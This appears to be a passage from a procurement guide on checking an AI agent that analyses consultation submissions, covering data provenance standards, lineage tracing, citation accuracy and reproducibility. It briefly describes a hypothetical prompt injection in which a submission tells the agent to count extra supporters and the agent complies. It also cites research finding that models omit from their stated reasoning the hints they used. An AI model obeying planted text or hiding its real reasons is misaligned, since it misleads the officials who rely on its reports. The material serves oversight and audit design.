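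The Data & Trust Alliance acknowledged another limit in its 2023 announcement, which described the standards as "less applicable to large language models trained with public, web-scale datasets". A web crawl collects text from millions of owners, written at different times and under different terms, so the source field would be filled in as "the public web", which is true but useless. The standards suit bounded collections with an identifiable owner, such as the submissions and the journey-time table, which are the data that matter most to the ministry.

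### Version 1.0.0 and the OASIS draft

The Alliance released version 1.0.0 of its standards in July 2024. Its executive director, Saira Jesani, explained in Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024) that the working group had reduced the eight categories to three standards after trials with more than 50 organisations. The group kept what it considered the essential facts about where a dataset came from, how it was made, and whether others may legally use it.

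Most of the original questions seem to remain after the regrouping. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from an unofficial open-source project that demonstrates the standards, counts 22 fields in version 1.0.0: eight on source, six on provenance and eight on use. According to Garrepy, the new version has more precise questions about privacy technologies and about the consent wording that people saw when they gave their data. For the bridge consultation, that wording is the privacy notice on the online form, which the 800 people who wrote letters may never have seen.

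Any buyer can use a suggestion IBM made during the trials, which is to ask for the name of the privacy tool instead of asking whether the data is anonymised (*Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards*, 2024). People can answer the second question correctly only if they know several legal definitions of anonymisation. Most people who fill in a form can name the program they ran, and a specialist can then judge what it achieved. IBM also wanted the intended-use field to be mandatory, which would make it easier to check a dataset's suitability and licence.

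In 2025 the work moved to OASIS, an organisation that develops open technical standards. Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat sponsored a new committee to refine the Alliance's text. In March, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Kristina Podnar, the Alliance's senior policy director, had described version 1.0.0 as "about 80% there". The committee's charter, in OASIS's *Call for Participation*, extends the labels from whole datasets to single tables and columns. That would help with the journey-time table if one column came from satellite navigation devices and another from a map. The charter excludes labelling misinformation, on the grounds that users must judge for themselves whether data is true.

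Under the charter, finished standards were expected by late 2025, but minutes from OASIS (2025) show that the committee was still drafting the schema (the formal list of fields) that December. In *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, Bobbitt (2026) asked the committee to approve a draft at the end of April. Six of the eight voting members approved it: three from Cisco, two from Blue Street Data and one from IBM. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the draft, dated 7 May, to public comment until 12 June.

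A tender that requires only "compliance with the OASIS provenance standard" is therefore too vague. The ministry should name a version and check whether the committee has replaced the May draft. Alternatively, it could copy the eight fields into its own specification, so that the requirement wouldn't depend on the version.

### Other ways to document data

Several other formats are in use, and they serve different purposes.

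| Format | What it records | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or data card | Who made a dataset and why, what it contains, how people collected and labelled it, known biases | Fixed terms that software can compare |
| Croissant 1.1 | File structure, column names, history, terms of use | Explanations of why people made the choices they did |
| AI bill of materials | The models, datasets and software components in a product, with versions | How people collected the data and whom it describes |
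| EU summary of training content | Broad types of training data, large public datasets, the most heavily used websites | Individual documents; reference material; anything the agent retrieves |

Datasheets and data cards are written descriptions, a few pages long, for people to read. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) groups them with the Data Nutrition Label, a registration form with 55 questions, most of them answered in free text. Free text suits awkward facts, such as "the contractor rescanned 90 letters after a machine fault", but a buyer comparing forty datasets must read forty documents.

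A template from the AI Alliance, an industry and research group, shows how much such a card can require. Contributors have to describe their sources, their collection methods, the people who originally produced the data, and its known limitations. They may keep proprietary methods to themselves if they give enough information to satisfy the group's concerns about provenance. A ministry could offer the same compromise to an integrator that refuses to reveal how it built its filter.

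Croissant is metadata (data about data) that software can read. The Open Data Institute says version 1.1, which it co-wrote, can express a dataset's history in W3C's PROV model and carry conditions such as "non-commercial use" in a standard form. An agent could read these conditions before using a dataset, but they are only as reliable as what the publisher entered, and the agent can't tell from the file whether the publisher had the right to set them.

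An AI bill of materials lists a product's components, much like the ingredients list on a food packet. OASIS distinguishes its own work from one such effort, by the Open Source Security Foundation, which mainly concerns software supply chain security. The list is most useful to the ministry as an inventory. The ministry could learn from it that the product contains a journey-time table, and comparing two versions would show that the integrator replaced the table in an update.

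In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the public summaries that developers of general-purpose models have to write about their training content. For text collected from the web, developers are asked to name the sites that supplied the most content. The ministry could learn from a summary that a developer had used a regional newspaper's website, but not whether the training data included a particular article about the bridge. The summaries can help the ministry compare models, particularly if it needs one that can read a minority language, but they won't help anyone check a sentence in the agent's report.

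### How complete the records are

In 2023, the Data & Trust Alliance found that existing metadata consistently recorded only one of its eight kinds of information, the generation date. Five more relied on categories that companies already knew but did not record reliably. For instance, companies understand the label for personal data, but many datasets that contain personal data don't carry it. The Alliance had to create the field for intended use.

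IBM, which uses many datasets from other organizations, had the same trouble. It reports that public provenance information can be wrong or missing, so its staff have to find the details by hand. Montgomery (2024), in *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency*, adds that companies that combine data from many sources often do not disclose how it was collected, and that some third parties republish data as if it were their own. Such republishing is a particular risk for the ministry, because an integrator might name the company that sold it the journey times as their source when that company had copied them from a university project that ended in 2019.

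Neither organisation published counts, so these statements show what kind of gap to expect but not how often it occurs. Outsiders also can't easily check how the Alliance's members fill in the fields. Podnar (2025) told the OASIS committee in *Use cases and data source mapping* that members' values were under a non-disclosure agreement and would need heavy editing before she could share them.

Wide use of a metadata format doesn't show that the data's origins are documented. The Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Software can generate part of this metadata automatically from what a site already stores, such as file names and column types, but it can't determine who answered a survey in 2019 or what they had agreed to.

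A buyer can measure completeness for its own purchase. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, can supply the questions, such as whether a document mentions collection methods, licences, manual review of records, versions and separate figures for different groups. If the integrator supplies records for 20 reference datasets with eight fields each, and 136 of the 160 fields contain an entry, the records are 85% complete. But if 14 of the 24 gaps are in the field for generation method, the ministry knows how the data was generated for only 6 of the 20 datasets (30%). It should ask for completeness by field as well as in total, much as it asks for coverage by channel.

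An entry can also be false, and the *TEDI* questions cover only whether a document mentions something. The ministry could pick five of the 20 datasets at random, write to the original publishers and compare their answers with the integrator's records. In a similar internal check at IBM, ethics specialists reviewed the completeness and accuracy of records that developers and researchers had filled in, then discussed the difficulties with them. The specialists found that people usually struggled because the standards were unclear, and rarely because they lacked expertise.

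### What IBM measured

The main published measurement comes from IBM, which tested the standards in its clearance process, where staff decide whether developers may use a dataset. Over eight months, the average time to process a request fell by 58% for data from other companies and by 62% for IBM's own data, according to Montgomery.

It is unclear how much of this the standards caused. IBM changed its technology and procedures during the same months, and it calls the standards "a meaningful contributing factor" without estimating their share. IBM had no comparison group that kept the old forms. The number of requests was also rising fast, and by August 2024 it had passed the 2023 total. If many of the new requests were simple, the average would have fallen anyway. IBM also helped write the standards and sells data governance services, so it has an interest in a good result.

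Others repeated the figures without the caveat. The OASIS charter lists the 58% and 62% as results of testing the standards and does not mention the other changes. Garrepy writes that the standards increased data quality at IBM, but the company's case study had reported only that early observations pointed that way. The time it takes to clear a dataset is also weak evidence of whether an agent that uses it gives better answers. For the ministry, IBM's figures are only a reason to think that a common form saves staff time.

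### Good records about the wrong people

IBM says the standards are meant to help organisations judge whether data is suitable, representative and trustworthy. Representativeness is the hardest of the three to judge from a provenance record.

Suppose the integrator replaces the old journey times with an excellent new dataset. A well-known mapping company collected it in 2026 from navigation devices in cars, with the drivers' consent and under a clear licence for transport planning. All eight fields contain correct entries. The agent reads every row, cites the dataset, and calculates that the closure would add six minutes to the average journey. A second run gives the same figure.

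But 3,000 of the 10,000 daily crossings are on foot or by bicycle, and those people would need an extra 50 minutes to reach the next bridge. The average delay across all crossings would be (7,000 × 6 + 3,000 × 50) / 10,000, or 19.2 minutes, more than three times the figure in the report. Checking a random sample of the rows would not reveal the problem, because every row describes a car.

The record does contain a clue. It lists the generation method as "navigation devices in cars", and an alert reader would ask about pedestrians. But the same reader would be reassured to see "transport planning" listed as the intended use. A dataset card with a section on limitations might do better, and so might the separate figures by group that *TEDI* looks for. Still, the mapping company can't list every group that some future buyer will care about, and it could fairly say that nothing is missing from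 what it made, which was a dataset about driving.

So the ministry has to work out for itself whom the closure affects. Before the purchase, it can list drivers, bus passengers, cyclists, pedestrians, and the children who walk to the school on the far bank, then check which of these groups each reference dataset describes. It can also station two people at the bridge for a day to count who crosses. If the agent still has to use the car data, the ministry can add "no pedestrians or cyclists" to the provenance record and require the agent to repeat those words beside every figure it takes from the dataset.

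## Lineage: tracing an answer back to its sources

The note "no pedestrians or cyclists" helps only if the ministry can find every figure the agent calculated from the car data. For that it needs lineage, the chain of steps that connects a statement in the report to its inputs. A provenance record describes a dataset before the run, and lineage adds what the agent did with it.

### The W3C model

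The usual vocabulary for describing such chains comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), which uses "provenance" for the origin of data and for everything that happens to it later. The model describes entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a letter, a table or a sentence. An activity, such as scanning or counting, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The table below uses "responsible party" for this term to avoid confusion with AI agents.

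Seven relations connect these building blocks:

| Relation | What it connects | Example from the bridge consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity and an entity it draws on | The counting step used the classification table |
| Generation | An entity and the activity that made it | The classification step produced the table |
| Communication | Two activities, one using what the other made | The counting step used what the classification step produced |
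| Derivation | An entity and an earlier entity that shaped it | The figure 900 comes from the table |
| Attribution | An entity and a responsible party | The integrator's product wrote the report |
| Association | An activity and a responsible party | An official started the run |
| Delegation | Two responsible parties | The official acted for the ministry |

The relations run from later things to earlier ones, so a reader who doubts a figure can follow them backwards. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the article's record from the chart to a table of figures by region, and then to a government dataset and a list of regions. The record also lists Derek, who made both the table and the chart, and the company he worked for, so Betty can check each step separately and knows whom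 to ask.

PROV has a relation for derivation but no rule for deciding when it holds, so its users have to make that difficult judgement themselves. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. In the same way, an agent can open a submission and then write a sentence that uses nothing from it.

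### Tracing one sentence

The agent's report states that "900 submissions raised a safety objection". If the lineage is complete, an official can check this sentence in four steps.

1. The sentence links to the number 900 and to the short program that calculated it. The program counted the rows marked "safety: yes" in a classification table.
2. The table has 8,400 rows, one for each submission the agent opened. The official repeats the count in a spreadsheet and also gets 900, so the arithmetic is right.
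3. Each row links to the request that produced its label and to the text the model received. The row also gives the length of that text and the length of the original. In 1,200 rows the first number is smaller, because the software cut the submission off at 6,000 characters, or about two pages.
4. Each row also links to the original submission. The official opens one of the 1,200, a fourteen-page response from a bus company. The first two pages describe the company's routes. On page nine the company objects that its buses would have to turn across fast traffic on the diversion.

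So the model classified the 1,200 longest submissions from their first pages only. It marked 60 of them (5%) as safety objections, compared with 840 of the 7,200 submissions it received in full (11.7%). At 11.7%, about 140 of the long submissions would be safety objections, so the agent probably missed about 80. The true number may be larger, since a fourteen-page response has more room to raise a safety objection than a short one.

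The coverage log listed 1,200 truncated submissions, and the lineage record shows the ministry which statements they affect. The ministry can have the agent classify those submissions again in sections, repeat the count, and correct every sentence and chart that used the old table, without redoing the rest of the run. Until then, the report should read "the agent found 900 safety objections in 8,400 submissions, 1,200 of which it read only in part".

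### What each step has to record

The official could not have found the problem if the trace had recorded only that a classification tool ran 8,400 times without an error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, and describe what a record of a tool call should contain. For the counting step, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the counting step |
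|---|---|
| Tool, and the form of input it accepts | Row counter, version 2; takes a table and a condition |
| Arguments (the values the agent supplied) | Classification table of 9 June; "safety = yes" |
| Where each argument came from | Table: the classification step. Condition: the official's instruction |
| Result, including any error | 900; no error |
| Later uses of the result | First sentence of the summary; chart on page 4 |
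| Who or what acted, when, and with what permission | Integrator's agent, 9 June, 14:32; may read the table but not change it |

Ordinary logs often lack the third and fifth items. The third matters for security as well as accuracy, because an agent may treat text in a document as an instruction. Suppose a respondent writes that any software reading the submission should also count ten neighbours as supporters, and the agent does so. An ordinary log would show that the agent opened the submission and later ran a count, but not whether the extra ten came from the official's instruction or from the respondent.

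In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) built a way to capture such links while an agent is running. Their data model keeps W3C's three building blocks and adds types for AI. An AI agent is a type of responsible party, tool runs and requests to an AI model are activities, and prompts, responses and the AI model itself are entities. The AI model's entry includes its name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random its output is. The names and structure of the tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to other software.

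A programmer adds one line above each tool's code and passes requests to the language model through a small wrapper program. The software then stores each tool's inputs and outputs and every prompt and response as they occur. It also links each tool run to the requests that informed it. The first version records only an identifier and a name for the agent itself, although its data model can also hold version numbers and configuration.

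The test case came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers are developing an automated process for printing metal parts. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next one, and another program scores the options. An AI agent using GPT-4o then chooses a setting. Each choice feeds into the next decision, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation did not exist yet, so the researchers used a workflow that imitates the planned one.

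On this workflow, Souza and colleagues show how to answer five questions:

- Which inputs, back to the first sensor reading, led to a given decision?
- What did the agent decide for layer 2, which options did it have, and what reasons did it give?
- What were the exact prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- Which later steps did a decision influence?
- Where did faulty data enter, and which results did it reach?

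The ministry asked the last of these questions about its truncated submissions. But the evaluation shows only that people can use the record to answer such questions in one demonstration. Souza and colleagues did not measure how many links the software missed, or whether people found errors faster with it. Printing also suits the method well, because each layer involves one decision and a few numerical inputs. If the ministry's agent writes a paragraph from a prompt containing forty submissions, the record will link the paragraph to all forty, and someone will still have to work out which of them influenced it.

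### Rebuilding the links from a log

A buyer of an off-the-shelf product usually can't add code to it, and may get only a chronological log. Neighbouring entries may be unrelated, and a count may depend on a table from 3,000 entries earlier. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reconstructs the connections between entries after the run.

The program lists everything that each tool call returned and records the strings that identify each item, such as a file name, a storage number or a web address. If one of those strings appears in the arguments of a later call, the program links the item to that call. For example, the classification step returns a file called "labels-0609", and a later counting step names that file. Because links only run forwards in time, no step can depend on a result that did not exist yet.

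Many links leave no such exact match, so the program also looks for shared values, search terms and column names, and stores the matches as candidates. These matches can be coincidental. For example, if a traffic table in the ministry's log contains the figure 900, the program may suggest it as a source for the number of safety objections. A language model then reviews the draft graph and proposes changes, which the program accepts only if they refer to real entries and fit the order of events. The finished graph labels exact links, candidates and the model's changes separately. A buyer should insist on seeing these labels, because the three kinds deserve different amounts of trust.

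Wu and colleagues tried the program on a physics problem that required an agent to calculate a frequency for an imaginary hydrogen atom. The graph showed several constants feeding into one intermediate value, which fed into two further calculations. This would have been hard to see in the raw log. They also overlaid three runs of a genetics task and found that the lower-scoring runs contained detours that the best one avoided.

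They call the system preliminary. No standard set of correct graphs exists to test it against, so they marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 logs. They describe the first results as promising but give no figures. They have not tested very long logs or large collections, and they say that having a language model infer all the links from a full log does not scale. A run over 8,400 submissions would produce a very long log. Reconstruction also can't recover what the software never recorded. For example, if the log omits the length of the text the model received, later analysis of the log won't reveal that the text was truncated.

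### Retrieved, supporting and causing

A footnote can stand for three different connections between a sentence and a source. Suppose the report says that "the diversion route floods every winter" and cites submission 4,417.

- **The agent retrieved the source.** The software delivered submission 4,417 to the model before the model wrote the sentence. A log can establish this.
- **The source supports the sentence.** Someone who reads both agrees that the submission justifies the claim. This takes judgement, and the answer does not depend on whether the agent ever opened the submission.
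- **The source caused the sentence.** Without submission 4,417, the agent would have written something else. To find out, somebody has to remove the submission and run the task again.

Any of these can be true without the others. The agent may have retrieved and cited submission 4,417 even though it mentions only potholes. A submission that the filter set aside may describe the floods in detail, and so support the agent's sentence about them, even though it played no part in producing that sentence. Or a respondent may wrongly claim that the council plans to widen the diversion, and the agent may search the council's minutes for the plan and find a report on flooding. The respondent's submission then helped to cause the agent's sentence about the floods but gives no reason to believe it.

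A source can support a statement to varying degrees. If submission 4,417 says that the road floods "most winters", one reader will accept the citation and another will reject it. Wang and colleagues argue that reviewers need a threshold set in advance and should report how often they agree. The ministry could rule that a source must support both the subject of a sentence and the frequency it states.

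The test for cause can also mislead when sources overlap. If two other submissions mention the floods, the agent may write the same sentence without submission 4,417, and staff might conclude that it had no influence. They would need to remove all three. An agent's wording can also change from run to run, so they need several runs with the sources and several without. This is impractical for every sentence, but it may be worthwhile for the two or three on which a decision depends.

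Wang and colleagues sort links by how they were obtained. The software that runs the agent can record a link directly, a person or another model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. A citation is a declared link, the weakest of the three. A vendor's lineage diagram may show all three as identical arrows, so the ministry should ask which kind each arrow represents.

A vendor may offer more detailed logging, down to each fragment of a word that the model generates. According to Wang and colleagues, no amount of such detail shows whether a source supports an answer or caused it. They recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun a task with changed inputs, and on people who judge whether sources support claims.

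### How often citations are right

Researchers have measured whether a cited source supports an answer more often than whether the source led to the answer. At the consulting firm PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for *Cited but Not Verified*. Each model acted as a research agent, answering questions from a set of 130 in reports with links. A program extracted each sentence with its link and checked whether the page opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and supported its facts.

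For the 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of citations where the page supported the stated facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most citations would therefore pass if an official only opened the link and glanced at the page, even when the page doesn't support the facts.

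Accuracy fell as the agents did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score dropped from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. They suspect that models mix up facts when combining many passages. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which treats a link at the end of a passage as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, and a long report may contain more such passages. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. The result still matters to buyers because Huang and colleagues found that a program with many more searches covered far more of a subject, so a vendor could quote coverage from a long run and citation accuracy from a short one. The ministry should ask for both figures from the same run.

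Other tests give different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, with 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system reached 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so the ministry can't use any of these percentages to predict how well an agent will cite letters about a bridge.

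The same paper distinguishes invented sources from real sources that do not support the claim. Deloitte's report for the Australian department contained both. A program can catch many invented sources by looking up each title.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined the components of three open-source research systems to learn where citations go wrong. In each system, the components pass text to one another. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and a coordinating component assembles the report. The researchers compared sentences from each component with the material that component had received. They counted a mistake if the material did not support the sentence, if the sentence relied on material without a citation, or if it dropped some or all of the citations it needed.

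| Task of the component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying passages from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Coordinating and assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The second row shows the clearest pattern. AI-Q, which summarises all the results of a search together, makes mistakes far more often than MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which summarise one document at a time. The systems also use different models, and TrajectoryKit runs on a small one throughout, so the number of documents is not the only difference. The percentages are approximate because a language model assigned the labels, and its labels matched people's on 76% of the 50 sentences that people also checked.

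In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the finished reports began with the coordinating component. About 31% of that component's errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were citation faults. Hirsch and colleagues told the component to avoid uncited material and gave it original passages instead of another component's notes. Together, these changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%. A buyer could specifically ask an integrator to give the coordinating component original passages.

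These results favour having the ministry's agent classify one submission at a time and ordinary code count the labels. But the model needs the whole submission. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that, with the same model, the share of cited claims that their sources really supported rose from 45% to 58% when the model was given more of its sources. In a separate test with the correct sources supplied, the share rose from 37% to 58%, so finding the right document did not make up for showing the model too little of it.

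The ministry can measure citation accuracy on its own report. Two members of staff take 50 cited sentences at random, open the stored sources and independently judge whether each source supports its sentence, using a threshold they agreed beforehand. If 41 are supported, the rate is 82%, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 90%. They should also record how often they disagreed. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, graduate students with written guidelines and training still needed a third person to settle some of the 50 sentences they judged.

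### Summaries and full traces

A vendor may offer a summary of what its agent did instead of the trace. On 14 July 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US federal government, held a public session on a draft contract clause for language models. According to Alston Privacy, a site of the law firm Alston & Bird, commenters objected that requiring only summaries of intermediate processing "may give a false sense of security" and preferred access to the unsummarised reasoning.

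In the bridge consultation, a summary could state that the agent read the submissions, classified each one by theme and counted the safety objections. If it left out the length limit, an official would find nothing wrong with it. A model's summary can also leave out most of the steps, as coding agents' closing messages did in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study.

The commenters' remedy solves only part of the problem. A model's reasoning is text it generates before or between its actions, and that text can also be wrong or incomplete. For the bus company's response, it might read "this submission raises no safety concern". The model didn't receive page nine, and its reasoning can't mention the cut unless the software included a notice of it. The log of what the software sent to the model does show the cut.

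Reasoning text can also leave out things the model did receive. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Wu and colleagues cite, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions. Models that used a hint often did not mention it in their reasoning. The questions were exam-style, so the rate may differ for an agent that reads letters, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can omit the real reason. Wang and colleagues accordingly class stated reasons as declared links. They warn that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on something in its stored memory that it never mentions. The same caution applies to the "reasons" that a PROV-AGENT query returns, since these come from the model's response.

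The agent's reasoning is still useful for deciding what to investigate. If it includes a plan to search "the submissions database", an official may think to ask about the letters in the other folder. If it describes submission 4,417 as decisive, staff can remove that submission and see how the answer changes. Staff should check the reasoning against the log before relying on it.

Summaries are useful too, because nobody deciding on a bridge will read a log with tens of thousands of entries, and an official who receives only the log may end up checking nothing. Full traces also collect sensitive material in one place. Wang and colleagues note that a trace may contain personal data, confidential documents and passwords, and they recommend limiting what it stores and who can see it. In the ministry's trace, a respondent's account of her illness might appear in the original letter, in the extracted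 text and in several prompts.

Vendors also have commercial reasons to withhold records. An integrator's prompts and filter rules may be most of what distinguishes its product, and a model developer may fear that competitors will train their own models on its raw reasoning. But the official who found the truncation needed only the text that went into each classification, the label that came out, and the two lengths. An integrator can usually supply the submission text and the result without disclosing the wording of its prompt. If a dispute is about the prompt itself, an independent examiner could read it in confidence.

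A workable arrangement is a one-page summary backed by a complete log. Ordinary code should calculate the summary's figures from the log, so that "1,200 submissions read in part" appears even if the model would have omitted it. Each line of the summary should link to the log entries behind it. The official reads the summary, a few authorised staff can open the entries, and the full trace stays in restricted storage for audits and complaints.

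### Making the trace trustworthy as a record

A complete trace can still be false if someone has changed it. Wang and colleagues found that none of the tracing systems they compared described protection against later editing, though their survey does not cover every product. The operator of a system without such protection could delete or reorder entries. This is a minor concern for programmers debugging their own agents, but a serious one for buyers who use a vendor's log as evidence about that vendor.

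The first safeguard is to have the software that carries out a tool call write the trace entry, as PROV-AGENT's wrapper does, instead of asking the model afterwards what it did. Running this software in the ministry's own cloud account, and having it write to storage that the integrator can't alter, removes much of the risk.

Every entry also needs a timestamp from a clock that the model does not control. Staff can then check whether the agent opened each source before writing the sentence that cites it. If the agent wrote the sentence at 14:50 but opened the source at 15:10, it added the citation later. That may be harmless, but somebody should read that source with particular care.

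The software can use hashes to detect changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the hash of each log entry also covers the hash of the previous entry, nobody can remove or reorder entries without breaking the chain. The vendor could still alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it, so the ministry has the last hash sent to it as soon as the run ends and keeps its own copy. Anyone can later recalculate the chain and compare the result with that copy.

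The match would prove only that the log has not changed since then. If the bus company's response was wrongly labelled in the log, the hashes will still be valid. Wang and colleagues stress this difference between an unchanged log and an accurate one. They also point to a conflict with privacy, because removing sensitive text may remove what a checker needs. They suggest protecting the structure of the trace (its entries, links and order) without disclosing the contents. The ministry could then show an outside checker that no entry is missing while withholding the letters.

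A trace should contain each web page as the agent received it, with the time and a hash, because pages change. If the agent reads on the ambulance service's website on 9 June that the typical response takes 11 minutes, and the service corrects this to 14 on 20 June, a reader who follows the link in July will think the agent misquoted the page. W3C's model treats each version of a page as a separate entity for this reason. Where copyright or a licence rules out keeping the whole page, the ministry can try to agree on storing the passages that the agent used.

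The records have to last as long as people may question the decision. In the West Midlands case, the Copilot result appeared in a written report 48 days after the search, so a supplier that deleted its logs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence before the report existed. For the bridge, the ministry should keep the trace at least until the period for legal challenges has passed. It can delete the copies of personal details in the prompts much earlier if it keeps the original letters and the links to them.

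The contract has to state that the ministry owns the trace or may at least copy it. Some commenters at the July session wanted to exclude system-generated data, such as logs, from the outputs that the US government would own. Under a contract like that, an agency might own a report but have no right to the record of how the AI agent produced it.

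## Reproducibility: whether a second run gives the same answer

A trace shows how one run reached its answer, but not whether the agent would have reached the same answer an hour later. Suppose the ministry also asks its agent to recommend one of three plans for the bridge: close it fully, close it at weekends, or keep one lane open during the works. The agent recommends full closure. If a colleague enters the same instruction after lunch and the agent recommends keeping one lane open, both reports may still look well argued and have correct footnotes.

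### Repeatability, replay and re-performance

Vendors use "reproducible" for several different things, and a buyer needs separate words for them.

- **Repeatability** is agreement between runs of the same system on the same frozen inputs. The ministry makes a copy of the submissions and reference data that nobody can change, and runs the agent on it twenty times.
- **Replay** means reconstructing a past run from its stored inputs and tool results, without calling live sources again. An auditor can use it to go through the run of 9 June step by step.
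- **Re-performance** means that an independent person does the task again, by other means, to check the result. Two traffic engineers might read the submissions themselves and write their own recommendation.

Any of these can succeed while another fails. The agent's length limit cuts short the same 1,200 submissions in every run, so twenty runs might all report the same wrong count of 900 safety objections, when people who read the full texts would find about 980. A stored run can also replay exactly even when the agent is erratic. The record of 9 June will end in "full closure" whenever anyone opens it, even if a third of new runs end differently. And the engineers may confirm the recommendation after the integrator has deleted its logs. The ministry would then have good grounds for its decision but could not show a court how the agent reached the recommendation.

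The checks also address different complaints. Replay helps with "you can't explain where this answer came from", repeatability with "you would have got a different answer on another day", and re-performance with "the answer is wrong".

### Why two runs differ

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If "close" has a probability of 52% and "keep" has 48%, two runs will often produce different words at that point. When the temperature setting is zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

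On ordinary servers, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make every run identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

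The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch and splits up the sums in the fastest way for that batch size. The ministry's request therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

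The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs had almost nothing in common at the same positions. The answer can change as well as the wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of processors also affect the output, and models that reason at length are especially sensitive because an early rounding difference can redirect the chain of reasoning.

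The other causes have nothing to do with arithmetic:

- **Model versions.** A product may request a model by a name that does not fix the version. OpenAI offers a model under the name "chat-latest", and on 7 October 2026 it changed which version that name refers to. A product that used the name would have changed that day without any edit to its own code.
- **Prompts.** An update may alter the text that the integrator's software adds to the official's instruction. Officials also phrase the same request differently.
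- **Live sources.** Web pages and databases change between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds timeouts and rules for retrying, so a slow website can be enough to remove a source from one run.
- **Early choices.** An agent that first searches for "bridge closure" in one run and "losing the crossing" in another will read different submissions, and its later searches may differ too.

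### What a vendor can fix, and at what cost

| Cause | Remedy | Who can apply it | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature zero | Integrator | Many reasoning models lack the setting |
| Batching | Deterministic inference | Whoever runs the model's servers | Slower or more expensive service |
| Model version | Request a dated version | Integrator | Works only until the developer withdraws it |
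| Prompts | Number and freeze each version | Integrator; buyer for its own instruction | Small |
| Live sources | Run on stored copies | Integrator or buyer | Storage; copies go out of date |
| Early choices | Fix the order of work in ordinary code | Integrator | Agent adapts less to surprises |

Setting the temperature to zero does little on its own to make runs repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that across 60,000 runs of coding agents, the variation between runs never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose. A vendor may also offer a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises recording the seed but warns that it does not guarantee identical results from a remote service.

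Deterministic inference removes the effect of batching by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever else it is processing. When Thinking Machines switched to this method, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. But the method is slower. A separate set of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds in a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Other customers' requests may slow down too. Gond and colleagues measured a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer, and its output fell by 56% because all eleven went through the slower calculations.

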